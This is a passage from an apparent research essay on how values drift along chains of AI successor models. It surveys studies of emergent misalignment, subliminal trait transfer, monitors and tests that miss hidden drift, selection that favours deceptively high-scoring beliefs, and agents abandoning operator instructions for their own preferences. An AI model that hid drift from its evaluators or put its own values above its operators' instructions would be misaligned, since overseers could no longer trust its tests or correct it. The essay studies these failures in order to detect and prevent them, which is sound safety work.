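Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also consider walks whose restoring force is stronger in some directions than in others. After enough steps, the directions with the weakest restoring force dominate the PCA, even if there are only a few of them.

In the earlier example of 90 monitored dimensions and ten free ones, the participation ratio of the accumulated error across many chains is 100 after one handoff and about 15 after fifty, and it eventually approaches 10. The drift looks simpler over time because correction holds the 90 monitored dimensions in place, but it isn't becoming safer, since the error in the ten free dimensions keeps growing.

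The argument therefore depends more on the effective dimension of the errors that remain after correction than on whether three or more directions are free. Nobody appears to have measured that dimension.

The nearest evidence comes from comparisons of released models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, applies PCA to models' answers to moral questionnaires. Models from the same developer tend to cluster together. Many of the more capable recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are far from the human baseline, while smaller and earlier models are closer. This pattern could reflect a bias that several generations share. But the models also differ in size, training data and purpose, so the distances between them don't measure handoff error.

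A laboratory could measure the effective dimension of the random error more directly by training fifty successors from the same predecessor, varying only the random numbers used in training, and applying its usual corrections to each. It could then score them on several hundred traits, including many that it doesn't normally correct. The average difference from the predecessor would show the bias, and PCA of the spread among the fifty would estimate the dimension. The researchers would have to subtract the noise in the scores, because independent noise on each test looks like extra dimensions. They would also miss any drift in traits they hadn't thought to score.

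## Experiments that retrain one model and measure many traits

Published experiments are simpler than the one with fifty successors. Researchers retrain a model once for a narrow purpose and score it before and after on traits the training didn't target. Those traits count as unmonitored because nobody corrects them.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, made the broadest comparison. They retrained four small open models on either mathematics problems or programming tasks, and scored them on 15 dimensions largely unrelated to either. These included refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), stereotyping, power-seeking and acceptance of correction.

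### Two ways of teaching a task

Elcock and colleagues taught the models each task in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads worked solutions and learns to predict them word by word. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes 16 answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Each method has 60 scores, one for each of the 15 dimensions in each of the four models, averaged over the two tasks. A score counts as unchanged if there is statistical evidence that it moved by less than 5 percentage points.

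| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, ignoring direction | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Scores that changed | 18 | 3 |
| Scores that stayed the same | 32 | 47 |
| Unclear | 10 | 10 |

The largest shifts under supervised fine-tuning were a fall of 26 points and a rise of 18. Reinforcement learning may have done better partly because the model learns from its own answers instead of imitating someone else's. But the supervised runs used about twice as many training steps, at learning rates two to four times as high, so some of the gap may come from heavier training.

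Under supervised fine-tuning, 28 scores went up, 30 went down and two didn't move. The premise that errors average zero concerns repetitions of the same handoff, so this near-even split across traits doesn't establish it. If training on mathematics always lowered refusal by five points and always raised truthfulness by five, half the shifts would be upward but none would be random. Elcock and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and task only once, so their results can't separate bias from scatter. The shifts were often largest in safety, factuality and willingness to accept control, which suggests that errors aren't equally large in every direction.

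Several of the dimensions combine separate tests, and scores on the individual tests moved more than the combined scores. They moved 8.76 points on average and 67.6 in one case. Some of the extra movement is noise, because each test has fewer questions than the combination. The rest cancels out in the combined score when one part rises and another falls, as in the earlier example of a test that gives only the sum of honesty and tact.

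### What a divergence penalty does

Elcock and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning with a penalty on Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model. They tested three penalty weights on two of the models and counted 112 separate test scores.

| Weight of the penalty | Average shift | Scores that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 points | 27 |
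| 0.5 | 2.29 points | 13 |

This is good evidence that an anchor can protect traits nobody has named. The penalty applied only to text about mathematics and programming, yet at its highest weight it halved the drift on tests of quite different behaviour. Even then, 13 scores still changed, and another 53 were too uncertain to classify. The penalty also reversed improvements, because it pulls towards the original model whether a score has risen or fallen.

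If errors average zero, the earlier threshold rule implies that halving their size makes the safe period about four times as long. But these experiments had only one generation, so they don't test an anchor that stays fixed over many handoffs.

### Scores that recover while the model keeps changing

Elcock and colleagues also tested copies of each model saved during training. Under supervised fine-tuning, scores on most of the affected traits kept moving away from their original values. A few traits, including sycophancy in some runs, got worse early and then partly recovered. The model's internal activations moved further from the original model's with each saved copy, even while those traits' scores were recovering.

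This result is the closest in the study to the argument about drift. A developer who watched only the sycophancy score would conclude that the model was returning to its starting point, even though it was further away than ever by the internal measure. If some of that internal change involved values, they were drifting along directions that the test no longer detected.

The internal change may be unrelated to values. A model has to change internally to learn to solve competition problems, and this learning may account for most of the growing distance. Two models can also reach the same answers through different internal processes without having different values. Elcock and colleagues suggest that early training disturbs many features at once and later training is more specific to the task, which would let some behaviour recover.

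They also measured how well each model's activations separated examples of a trait from examples of its opposite, for seven traits. Changes in this separation mostly accompanied changes in behaviour, with absolute correlations ranging from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. Proving hidden drift would require finding a situation in which a model whose score has recovered behaves differently from the original.

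In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) retrained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of training answers that were subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked the model whether it would take resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needed. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct medical advice.

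| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the test could detect a drop of about 3 points, but it showed no drop in the model trained on 75% harmful answers. With reasoning off, the same model gave acceptable answers 30 points less often. The model's activations also shifted steadily as the harmful share of the training answers rose.

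The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it doesn't seem to have been hiding bad intentions. Kaplan thinks the reasoning overrides the altered inclinations. Even meaningless filler in place of the reasoning appeared to hide about half as much drift as the reasoning did, though that estimate is less certain.

The change in dispositions can still matter in a model that normally reasons before it acts, because operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and any later training would start from the altered weights. Kaplan's experiment shows that a good test can miss a large change in a model's dispositions, but not that ordinary training produces such changes. Kaplan induced this one on purpose with harmful data, and training on correct advice had far less effect.

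### Whether the shifts are random

Kaplan's model moved further in one direction as the harmful share rose, which is bias and not a random walk. The same is true of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

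The direction depended on what the training examples implied about the assistant. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, such as for a lesson. Betley and colleagues also trained another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with five random seeds. On average, the insecure-code versions became steadily more likely to choose misaligned options, while the secure-code versions levelled off or improved. Random errors would not have separated the two groups in this way.

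Models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests. Many release checks test only refusal, so they could miss most of the change in the models' behavior.

Such a bias can pass between models through data that looks harmless. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a student model trained on number sequences from a teacher with emergent misalignment can become misaligned too, even after researchers remove numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A laboratory might therefore inspect every training example its current model wrote for the next one and find nothing wrong.

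Harmless training can also be biased. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, retrained four models on four data sets and recorded how far their activations moved along seven trait directions, including honesty, power-seeking and corrigibility. A single axis explained 78.6% of the variance between the 48 runs. Movement along it meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. Each run contributed only its overall shift from start to finish, so this result is not the illusion that makes a random walk's path seem to follow only a few axes. Random shifts of the same sizes would very rarely have produced an axis that explained so much of the variance.

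Three of the four data sets came from research on harmful training, which may explain part of the pattern. But in the Llama and Gemma models, training on school mathematics moved the activations in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though not as far. If that holds for real handoffs, even ordinary training has a bias that evaluators could look for.

Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor from the seven directions. On new data sets it missed 4 of 217 saved copies whose rate of misaligned answers exceeded 6%, while monitors built on seven random directions missed 44%. The Nghiem monitor gave little advance warning. Across 24 harmful runs, it raised the alarm at the same point as a behavioural test in 16, earlier in four and later in four. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. That is a serious weakness in a chain of models, because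 each generation inherits the drift of earlier ones.

Their results also help interpret the internal movement that Elcock and colleagues found. Nghiem and colleagues trained one version of each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and another on harmless answers to the same questions. In Llama and Qwen, the harmless versions moved 72% and 65% as far along the trait directions as the dangerous ones. Yet across all four models, fewer than 0.5% of answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7% to 26% after dangerous training. A large internal shift is therefore weak evidence of harmful values unless its direction is known.

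Unrequested changes follow a pattern even when models are only rewriting text. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) treated each text as a point in a four-dimensional space of reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They asked models to change some of these and leave the rest alone, then measured how much of the movement was at right angles to the request. In the best model this was typically 0.718 of the total distance, so, by Pythagoras, the text moved about as far sideways as in the requested direction. Much of this sideways movement was predictable. For example, when users asked for harder text, the model also made it more formal, although the two can vary separately.

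A model's behaviour can also shift within a single long job, without any retraining. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 tasks in a row, with an instruction to put one value ahead of another, such as efficiency over security. The code contained comments in favour of the other value. GPT-5 mini followed the efficiency instruction at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. It rarely broke the instruction when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency.

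The agents drifted towards values that they had presumably acquired in training. Those values acted rather like a restoring force, pulling the agents back to their own preferences rather than to the operator's instructions. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception, since its clearest drift was away from privacy. Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, all involving security or privacy, with ten runs for each setting. The experiments involved no handoff, but an agent that spent days preparing its successor's training data might depart from its instructions in a similar way, and the resulting errors would be biased.

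### Correcting a list of known failures

None of the experiments so far corrected some traits and then looked for drift in others. Kaplan describes one that came close, by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned in other ways. Further safety training on chat-style questions made its answers to such questions look aligned, but it still misbehaved largely as before when it worked as an agent, which the training hadn't covered.

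Correction can also increase side effects. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model better at changing a text's difficulty or formality on request. When the reward depended only on the attribute the user had asked to change, the average sideways share of the movement rose from 0.147 to 0.366. When the reward also counted unwanted changes to the other attribute, the share was 0.160, less than half as much. The original model's 0.147 was low partly because it copied 13% of the texts unchanged, which caused no side effects.

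In Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents can correct a model's failures. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 one of ten failures to fix in a small open model. The ten included sycophancy, deception, power-seeking and privacy violations. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, read its score and tried again. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had not seen.

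In these runs, Chen and colleagues checked for side effects with three benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They note that fixing one failure can worsen another, so they also ran searches that addressed all ten failures together. These searches rejected any method that significantly worsened one of the ten. The searches also covered two other behavioural traits, rejecting any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more aware that it was being tested.

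In one of the joint searches, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. The best data set had about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This is strong evidence that AI systems can correct monitored dimensions with little effort, but it doesn't show what happens to the others. If the winning data had made the model less patient with disagreement, no check in the search would have rejected it for that reason. The search could even have created a bias, because choosing the highest score out of 50 attempts pushes down any trait that trades off against the ten monitored traits, though it has no consistent effect on traits unrelated to them.

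Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm capabilities they didn't measure, and that agents have nothing to work on when a failure has no benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises a related concern that automated safety research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a misaligned successor.

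### From one step to many

Researchers chose which traits to measure in these experiments, and those traits may not be typical. Developers test for refusal and sycophancy because they worry about them, and they have already trained models on both. That training may have pushed these traits far from where they started, which leaves them more room to drift back. Traits that nobody has trained could drift less because they lack that room, or more because no training has made them robust.

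The size of a single shift is also little help in predicting where a chain of models will end up. Supervised fine-tuning shifted scores by about 5 points on average. If successive shifts were independent and averaged zero, thirty of them would typically add up to about 27 points. If every handoff lowered a score by 5 points, it would fall from 100 to zero in twenty handoffs. If later training tended to undo earlier shifts, as it partly did for sycophancy, the total might never get much beyond the first 5 points.

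## Chains of models in simulation and in experiment

Researchers test directly whether errors add up or level off by building a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output. Most of this work concerns *model collapse*, the decline in quality when models learn from text or images that earlier models produced.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) starts with a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each model is a normal distribution. Each generation draws a fixed number of samples from its predecessor and takes their mean and variance as its own. The samples never average exactly to the predecessor's mean, so the mean takes a random step. This step is as likely to be up as down and averages zero, but nothing corrects it afterwards.

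Suppose the distribution describes a model's patience, which varies from one answer to the next with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each successor learns from 25 of its predecessor's answers. From one model to the next, the mean then typically shifts by a fifth of the current standard deviation. Here is one possible chain.

| Generation | Step in the mean | Mean | Standard deviation | Root-mean-square distance of the mean over many chains |
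|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.16 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.28 |
| 3 | +0.22 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| 4 | +0.07 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 5 | −0.16 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The values in the right-hand column grow with the square root of the number of generations, as in any random walk. This chain ends closer to the start than most because its last step happened to go back toward it.

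The standard deviation, by contrast, tends to shrink. Each estimate of the variance is right on average, but changes compound across generations, and a rise of 20% followed by a fall of 20% leaves 96% of the original. With 25 samples, the variance in a typical chain halves about every 16 generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance eventually falls to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

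In nearly every chain, the mean stops moving as the standard deviation vanishes. The expected distance still grows because a few chains first become very variable and travel a long way. Unless the samples are tiny, half of all chains settle within about 0.8 original standard deviations of the start, and about one in ten settles more than 3 away. A larger sample delays settling but hardly changes where the chains end up.

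So a chain that copied values in this way would eventually stop drifting. Its models would become more uniform and therefore easier to copy, and later generations would preserve the level of patience that earlier ones had reached by chance.

The walk continues if something keeps the models' output varied. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) hold the variance at 1 and model retraining as a random walk. The sample size determines the length of each step, and the estimation method determines its direction and any bias. The variance of the mean is the sum of 1/n over all generations, where n is the number of samples each generation learns from. To keep that sum finite, n has to grow faster than linearly with the generation number. Doubling n each generation limits the total error variance to twice that of the first generation. If the estimates are substantially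 biased, n has to grow faster still.

Rare behaviour can disappear altogether. If a successor learned only from 2,500 of its predecessor's answers, a value that appears in 0.04% of answers, which is more common than most on Huang and colleagues' list, would have a 37% chance of appearing in none of them. In Shumailov and colleagues' model, a lost value can never come back. The errors still average zero, because the few values that survive become more common. A real successor, however, also learns from other text and might pick up the value there.

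Shumailov and colleagues also ran chains of nine generations with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles as the original data. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Perplexity was 34 after training on the articles themselves, and it rose by 20 to 28 points when each generation trained only on its predecessor's output. When training also included a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

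### Keeping some of the original data

*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) works out how much it helps to train each new model partly on original data. Diffusion models generate images by starting with noise and gradually removing it. In the paper, a share α of each generation's training data is fresh samples from the original distribution, and the rest is the previous model's output.

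Mixing brings the training data closer to the original before the new model is trained. Khelifa and colleagues use a measure of divergence that behaves like a squared distance, so mixing multiplies it by (1 − α)². Training then adds a new error. An error from m generations back therefore still contributes, with weight (1 − α)^(2m).

| Share of original data | Weight of an error from one generation back | Weight of an error from ten generations back | Long-run total if each generation adds 1 |
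|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.000001 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 0.01 | practically zero | 1.01 |

The totals are the same as for a monitored dimension on which developers remove a fraction α of the difference at each handoff. But the theorem covers fewer cases than the table, because it requires the errors to be small and to shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. For errors that never fall below some floor, Khelifa and colleagues prove that the divergence can't settle at zero, but not that it stays bounded.

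The experiments fit the theory. Over 20 generations on artificial ten-dimensional data, the samples spread out steadily with 10% original data, degraded moderately with 50% and stayed stable with 90%. This spreading differs from the Gaussian case, where the samples shrink towards a point.

Like the anchors discussed earlier, original data limit drift even in traits that nobody has named. Even 10% original data keeps the total error low if each generation's error is small.

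The theory assumes a supply of fresh samples from the right distribution. For patience, that would mean new answers from A, or from people whose patience sets the standard. A laboratory that reuses one fixed set of answers pulls every generation towards that set, including its accidental features. As with a divergence penalty, the pull may be weak in situations the data don't cover, however much of A's data the laboratory keeps.

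Laboratories could also keep the data from every generation. Xu and colleagues cite Gerstgrasser and others, who found that this controls the error in simple regression models. In the Gaussian case with fixed variance, the nth generation's new error then shifts the average by only 1/n of its size. As with the shrinking errors considered earlier, the root-mean-square distance never exceeds 1.28 times the first error. However, the tendencies of old models also stay in the data.

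### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A laboratory that has to train on its current model's output may not be able to remove unwanted traits by inspecting that output. In *subliminal learning*, a teacher model passes a trait to a student through data that seem unrelated to it. Misalignment can pass this way through lists of numbers, as described earlier.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied harmless traits. They told a teacher model that it loved wolves, for example, and asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything else, trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences, and asked it to name its favourite animal. In one setting, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before this training and in 50.4% afterwards.

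The effect did not appear in experiments where the teacher and student had different base models. A successor would therefore probably be safe from it if built on a newly trained base, but might not be if it started from its predecessor's weights.

Nief and colleagues found narrower limits on when a trait passes to a student model. When students learned through low-rank adaptation, which restricts how the weights can change, the trait didn't pass under a very tight restriction, passed strongly under a looser one, and faded as the restriction was loosened further. It disappeared under full fine-tuning. They conclude that the effect is an artefact of low-rank adaptation. That may be right for the open models they tested, but the original experiments also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI hasn't published how that service trains models.

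The trait also depended on context. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers was tested with the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that it was trained with. When Nief and colleagues tested it with an empty system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. In their tests on cats and eagles, switching off the learned changes at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. They see this as evidence that subliminal learning is fragile. It is also a problem for evaluators, because a test with the wrong prompt would miss nearly all of the inherited preference.

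These experiments cover a single handoff of a trait that the researchers had put into the teacher. They show that an error already present in one generation can pass to the next despite careful inspection of the data, but they don't show that subliminal learning adds error.

### Selecting successors by their test scores

In the chains described so far, each model has had one successor. A laboratory might instead train several candidates and build on whichever scores best. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates this with a population of models. Each model is a set of beliefs, and each belief has two numbers: an alignment signal, which is its effect on test scores, and a true value, which is its effect on the world. Models with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation. A belief counts as deceptive if its signal is positive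 and its true value is negative, although nothing in the simulation tries to deceive anyone.

In the simplest version, models copy their parents exactly, and only the correlation between signal and true value varies between settings. With no correlation, true value is an unmonitored dimension. Across 50 runs, the final true value averaged −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.12. This resembles an unbiased random walk, in which single runs end on either side of zero. With perfect correlation, the average was 0.40. Test scores were about 0.4 in both cases, so they could not be used to tell how much good the models did.

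These averages follow from the set-up, because selection raises the signal by about 0.4 and true value rises by that amount times the correlation. The simulation also shows considerable scatter. Even at a correlation of 0.8, runs differed in how many deceptive beliefs became permanent.

Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs have a high signal and a high true value, neutral ones have low values of both, and deceptive ones have a high signal and a negative true value. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. The 10% is the size of one cluster, while the 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative true value, whichever cluster it came from, so the share of deceptive beliefs did not necessarily triple. If each cluster had a standard deviation of 1 in both directions and the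 other 90% of beliefs were half benign and half neutral, about 26% of beliefs would be deceptive by the broader count before any selection.

The deceptive cluster should still grow somewhat. It has the same average signal as the benign cluster, so selection favors neither over the other, and both grow at the expense of the neutral cluster. If selection eliminated the neutral cluster in this example, the deceptive cluster would grow from 10% to 18%. The key assumption is that harmful beliefs score as well on tests as good ones.

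Mutation, in which a successor swaps some inherited beliefs for random new ones, gives selection more variation to act on. Under strong selection, it raised the final test score from about 0.70 to 0.96. True value, which the test was meant to measure, didn't improve and was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak selection.

Eicher also tried different kinds of test, comparing each with a fixed baseline:

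- Scoring models with a version of the test built around coverage, meaning the share of beliefs that a test can detect, made no significant difference to test scores.
- Tests that changed to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060.
- Evaluators that improved over time cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell and the gain in true value was not quite significant.
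- Improving evaluators, changing tests and mutation together cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, with test scores about the same as the baseline.

Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough. Combining all three did best, but he didn't test pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary. Mutation alone raised test scores by 0.150, which may have offset the loss of 0.101 from better evaluators.

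The benefit of better evaluators is also close to an assumption. The simulation represents them by raising the correlation between signal and true value over time, so selecting on the signal must favour true value. The hard question is whether real evaluators can achieve this. Coverage has a similar limitation in this model, because a wider test measures the signal of more beliefs, but a deceptive belief still has a good signal when tested. Wider coverage would help in the argument about drift, where tests miss some dimensions altogether.

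### Passing text along a chain

Retraining a language model dozens of times is expensive. A cheaper experiment is to have one model rewrite a text and pass the result to the next, as in the children's game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), by a team at the French research institute Inria, tracks how the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts change along such chains.

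The researchers were looking for *attractors*, which are states that texts with different starting points move towards. An attractor brings together chains that start apart, whereas a random walk spreads apart chains that start together. They found both biases and attractors, and the attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length. The strength and position of the attractors depended on the starting text, the instructions, the model and its size.

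An attractor limits how far a text can go, but it pulls the text towards whatever the models tend to produce, which may be far from the original, so it can't be relied on to preserve values. If a chain that starts with a polite text and one that starts with a rude text end in the same place, at least one of them has moved away from its starting point.

*Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a longer chain, in which 50 agents retold a story one after another. The story changed in bursts, passing unaltered through several agents between changes. The researchers call this result preliminary, and it comes from a single chain. If handoffs between models followed the same pattern, a run of successors with no measurable change would be weak evidence that the next one would also be unchanged.

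### Cycles of conversation and revision

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift within a conversation settles at a stable level. They gave three open models a passage to rewrite over eight turns, always in three bullet points and a formal tone, while the user kept asking for something more casual. At each turn they measured how far a model's next-word predictions diverged from GPT-4.1's. The divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing. It also stayed within a narrow range in simulated customer-service conversations, where two reminders of the user's goal reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%.

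To test for a restoring force, Dongre and colleagues plotted the change in divergence at each turn against the current level of divergence and fitted a straight line. A negative slope means high levels tend to fall and low levels tend to rise. All their slopes were negative, but the test is weak for three reasons.

First, the slope is −1 when each turn's divergence is independent of the one before, and four of the six slopes they report lie between −0.96 and −1.25. That fits a process in which no error accumulates from turn to turn, so there is none to restrain. Second, eight turns give only seven changes, and even a true random walk produces a negative slope on average in so short a series. Third, one slope is −2.4, which, taken literally, means that each deviation leads to a larger one in the opposite direction, so the process is unstable.

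The effect of reminders is also less consistent than Dongre and colleagues suggest. In the rewriting task, the estimated stable level with reminders was lower for the smaller Llama model (17.6, down from 20.4) but higher for the larger one (15.7, up from 14.8). A stable distance from GPT-4.1 also doesn't imply a stable position, because a model can move a long way around a reference point while staying equally far from it.

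Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) come closer to a chain of successors in *SAHOO*, a study of what they call recursive self-improvement. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness. In each of up to 20 cycles, the model answered, a scoring system evaluated the answer, and the model received a new prompt to improve it. Quality rose by 18% in programming, 17% in mathematics and 4% in truthfulness.

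Sahoo and colleagues measured drift with an index that compares each answer with the first one in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical pattern. The index rose at first, then levelled off at roughly 0.35 to 0.40 within three to five cycles. The design made this apparent settling likely, because a run stopped if the index passed 0.44 and so no chain could go on drifting beyond that point. The study had no comparison runs without these safeguards. The paper also gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

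The index counts even harmless changes, such as replacing a wrong first answer to a mathematics problem with a correct one. The model's weights never changed, so only the answer improved.

Longer histories are possible if models keep notes. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built a society of 1,238 simulated people from World Values Survey respondents and gave each a position on the two axes of the survey's cultural map. The agents discussed topics such as the retirement age and water limits for farmers, and each carried a summary of its past conversations into the next. Agents averaged about six conversations of nearly ten turns each. Atif and colleagues ran the society with three models and used a fourth to judge the values each agent expressed.

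Initially, 19.8% of agents were assigned moderate positions on both axes. By the final assessment, that share had fallen to 13.0% with GPT-4o, 7.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6% with Gemma 4. The share with traditional and survival values grew from 10.3% to 18.4%, 37.2% and 39.2%, respectively. The shift was in the same direction for all three models, which come from two companies, and this suggests a bias rather than a random walk.

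Little of this shift seems to have happened during the conversations. The percentages compare the values that Atif and colleagues assigned with those the agents finally expressed. More than half of the agents did not express their assigned values even in their first two conversations. By a strict standard, only 1.9% to 6.4% changed after that. These figures may be slightly low because they compare the first two conversations with a full history that includes them.

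Removing the agents' demographic details made GPT-4o and Gemini much better at expressing the assigned values from the start. In that smaller test, with 82 agents, the moderate group no longer shrank with GPT-4o but still shrank with the other two models. Some of the bias may therefore come from what the models associate with a person's age, country or occupation.

For a chain of successors, the early failure may matter more than the later stability. A handoff gives a new system its values, which is closer to assigning a persona than to continuing a conversation. If most of the error occurs when a system takes on its values, the next handoff can add more even if the system stays stable for a long time in between. But a written persona is a crude substitute for training, so the failure rate for agents can't be used to estimate the rate for successors.

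### Why conversations are weak evidence about training

A conversation changes the text but not the model, so any restoring force comes from the model's trained habits, which a handoff to the next model can change. Suppose that half of any departure from a model's habitual level of patience disappears at each turn, and that each handoff adds an independent error to that level. After fifty handoffs, the habitual level has typically moved by about seven times the size of one error. Every model in the chain is still perfectly stable within a conversation, so an evaluator who measured only that stability would give the first and last models the same score.

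Each new conversation also starts from the same weights, so a shift in one doesn't carry over to the next unless the system stores it, as the agents' notes did. Training a successor includes no such reset unless its developers add one.

Conversation drift would affect training more directly if a laboratory trained its next model on long transcripts. Suppose a model has its usual patience early in a conversation but is slightly less patient, by an amount d, in late turns, and that its successor's usual patience is the average over the turns it is trained on. If half the training data come from late turns, each successor is d/2 less patient than the model before it. The drift within any one conversation never exceeds d, but after thirty successors patience has fallen by 15d.

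## Drift under constant performance in brains, genomes and cultures

Chains of language models are short and recent, but brains, genomes and human cultures have been changing for much longer. In each, performance can stay steady while the underlying parts keep changing, much as a model's honesty score might stay steady while its patience drifts.

### Changing neurons behind a stable skill

In *representational drift*, the neural activity behind a familiar task changes over days or weeks, although the animal performs as well as before. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) also requires that the change not tend to reverse, which excludes fluctuations around a fixed pattern.

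*Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (Rule, Loback and colleagues, 2020) analysed recordings from the posterior parietal cortex of mice running through a virtual maze 4.5 metres long. Patterns on the walls indicated whether to turn left or right at the end. The mice had trained for four to eight weeks, and their performance was steady. Many neurons in this part of the brain fire mainly when the mouse is at one place. Of the neurons with a strong preference for one place, 60% changed that preference within two weeks and 80% within thirty days.

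Rule and colleagues then estimated each mouse's position from a weighted sum of its neurons' activity. When they fitted the weights to a single day, the estimate for that day was off by about 47 centimetres, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing. The same weights did worse on other days, and the error grew with the gap between days.

Rule and colleagues found that most of the drift was in directions that don't affect the information about position, as the argument predicts. But the rest was larger than chance would explain, so one set of weights would not work indefinitely. Since the mice still performed well, other parts of the brain presumably adjust to the new activity. In a simulation, changing the weights by about 10% a day was enough to keep up. This adjustment keeps two parts of the brain consistent with each other without returning either to its earlier state, as when a laboratory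 compares each model only with its predecessor.

The drift was also more orderly than a free random walk. Rule and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all the days together, and it did much better on the real recordings than on simulated random drift of the same size. In three of the four mice, the simulation matched the data once they confined its drift to 14 to 26 dimensions, about a fifth of the total. That is a low effective dimension for a population of neurons, but far more than the three a random walk needs to be transient.

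Some neural activity hardly drifts. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* found that neurons in the olfactory bulb responded to odours in much the same way over months. Where responses do drift, the relations between them can be steadier. *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) found that the pattern of angles between the brain's responses to different stimuli changed a little from session to session, but no more over long gaps than over short ones. The activity seems to rotate as a whole, which changes each response but preserves the angles between them.

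Not all of the change is spontaneous. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* links the direction of drift to what the animals see, and *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* attributes part of the drift to changes in how animals take in a stimulus. To the extent that the steps have such causes, researchers could identify them, and the steps need not average to zero.

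### A random walk among equally good solutions

A network with two weights shows how activity can change without affecting performance. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the task requires ab = 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) solve it equally well, as does every point on the curve ab = 1. Learning corrects noise that pushes the weights off the curve, because the output becomes wrong, but nothing reverses movement along the curve, where the output stays right.

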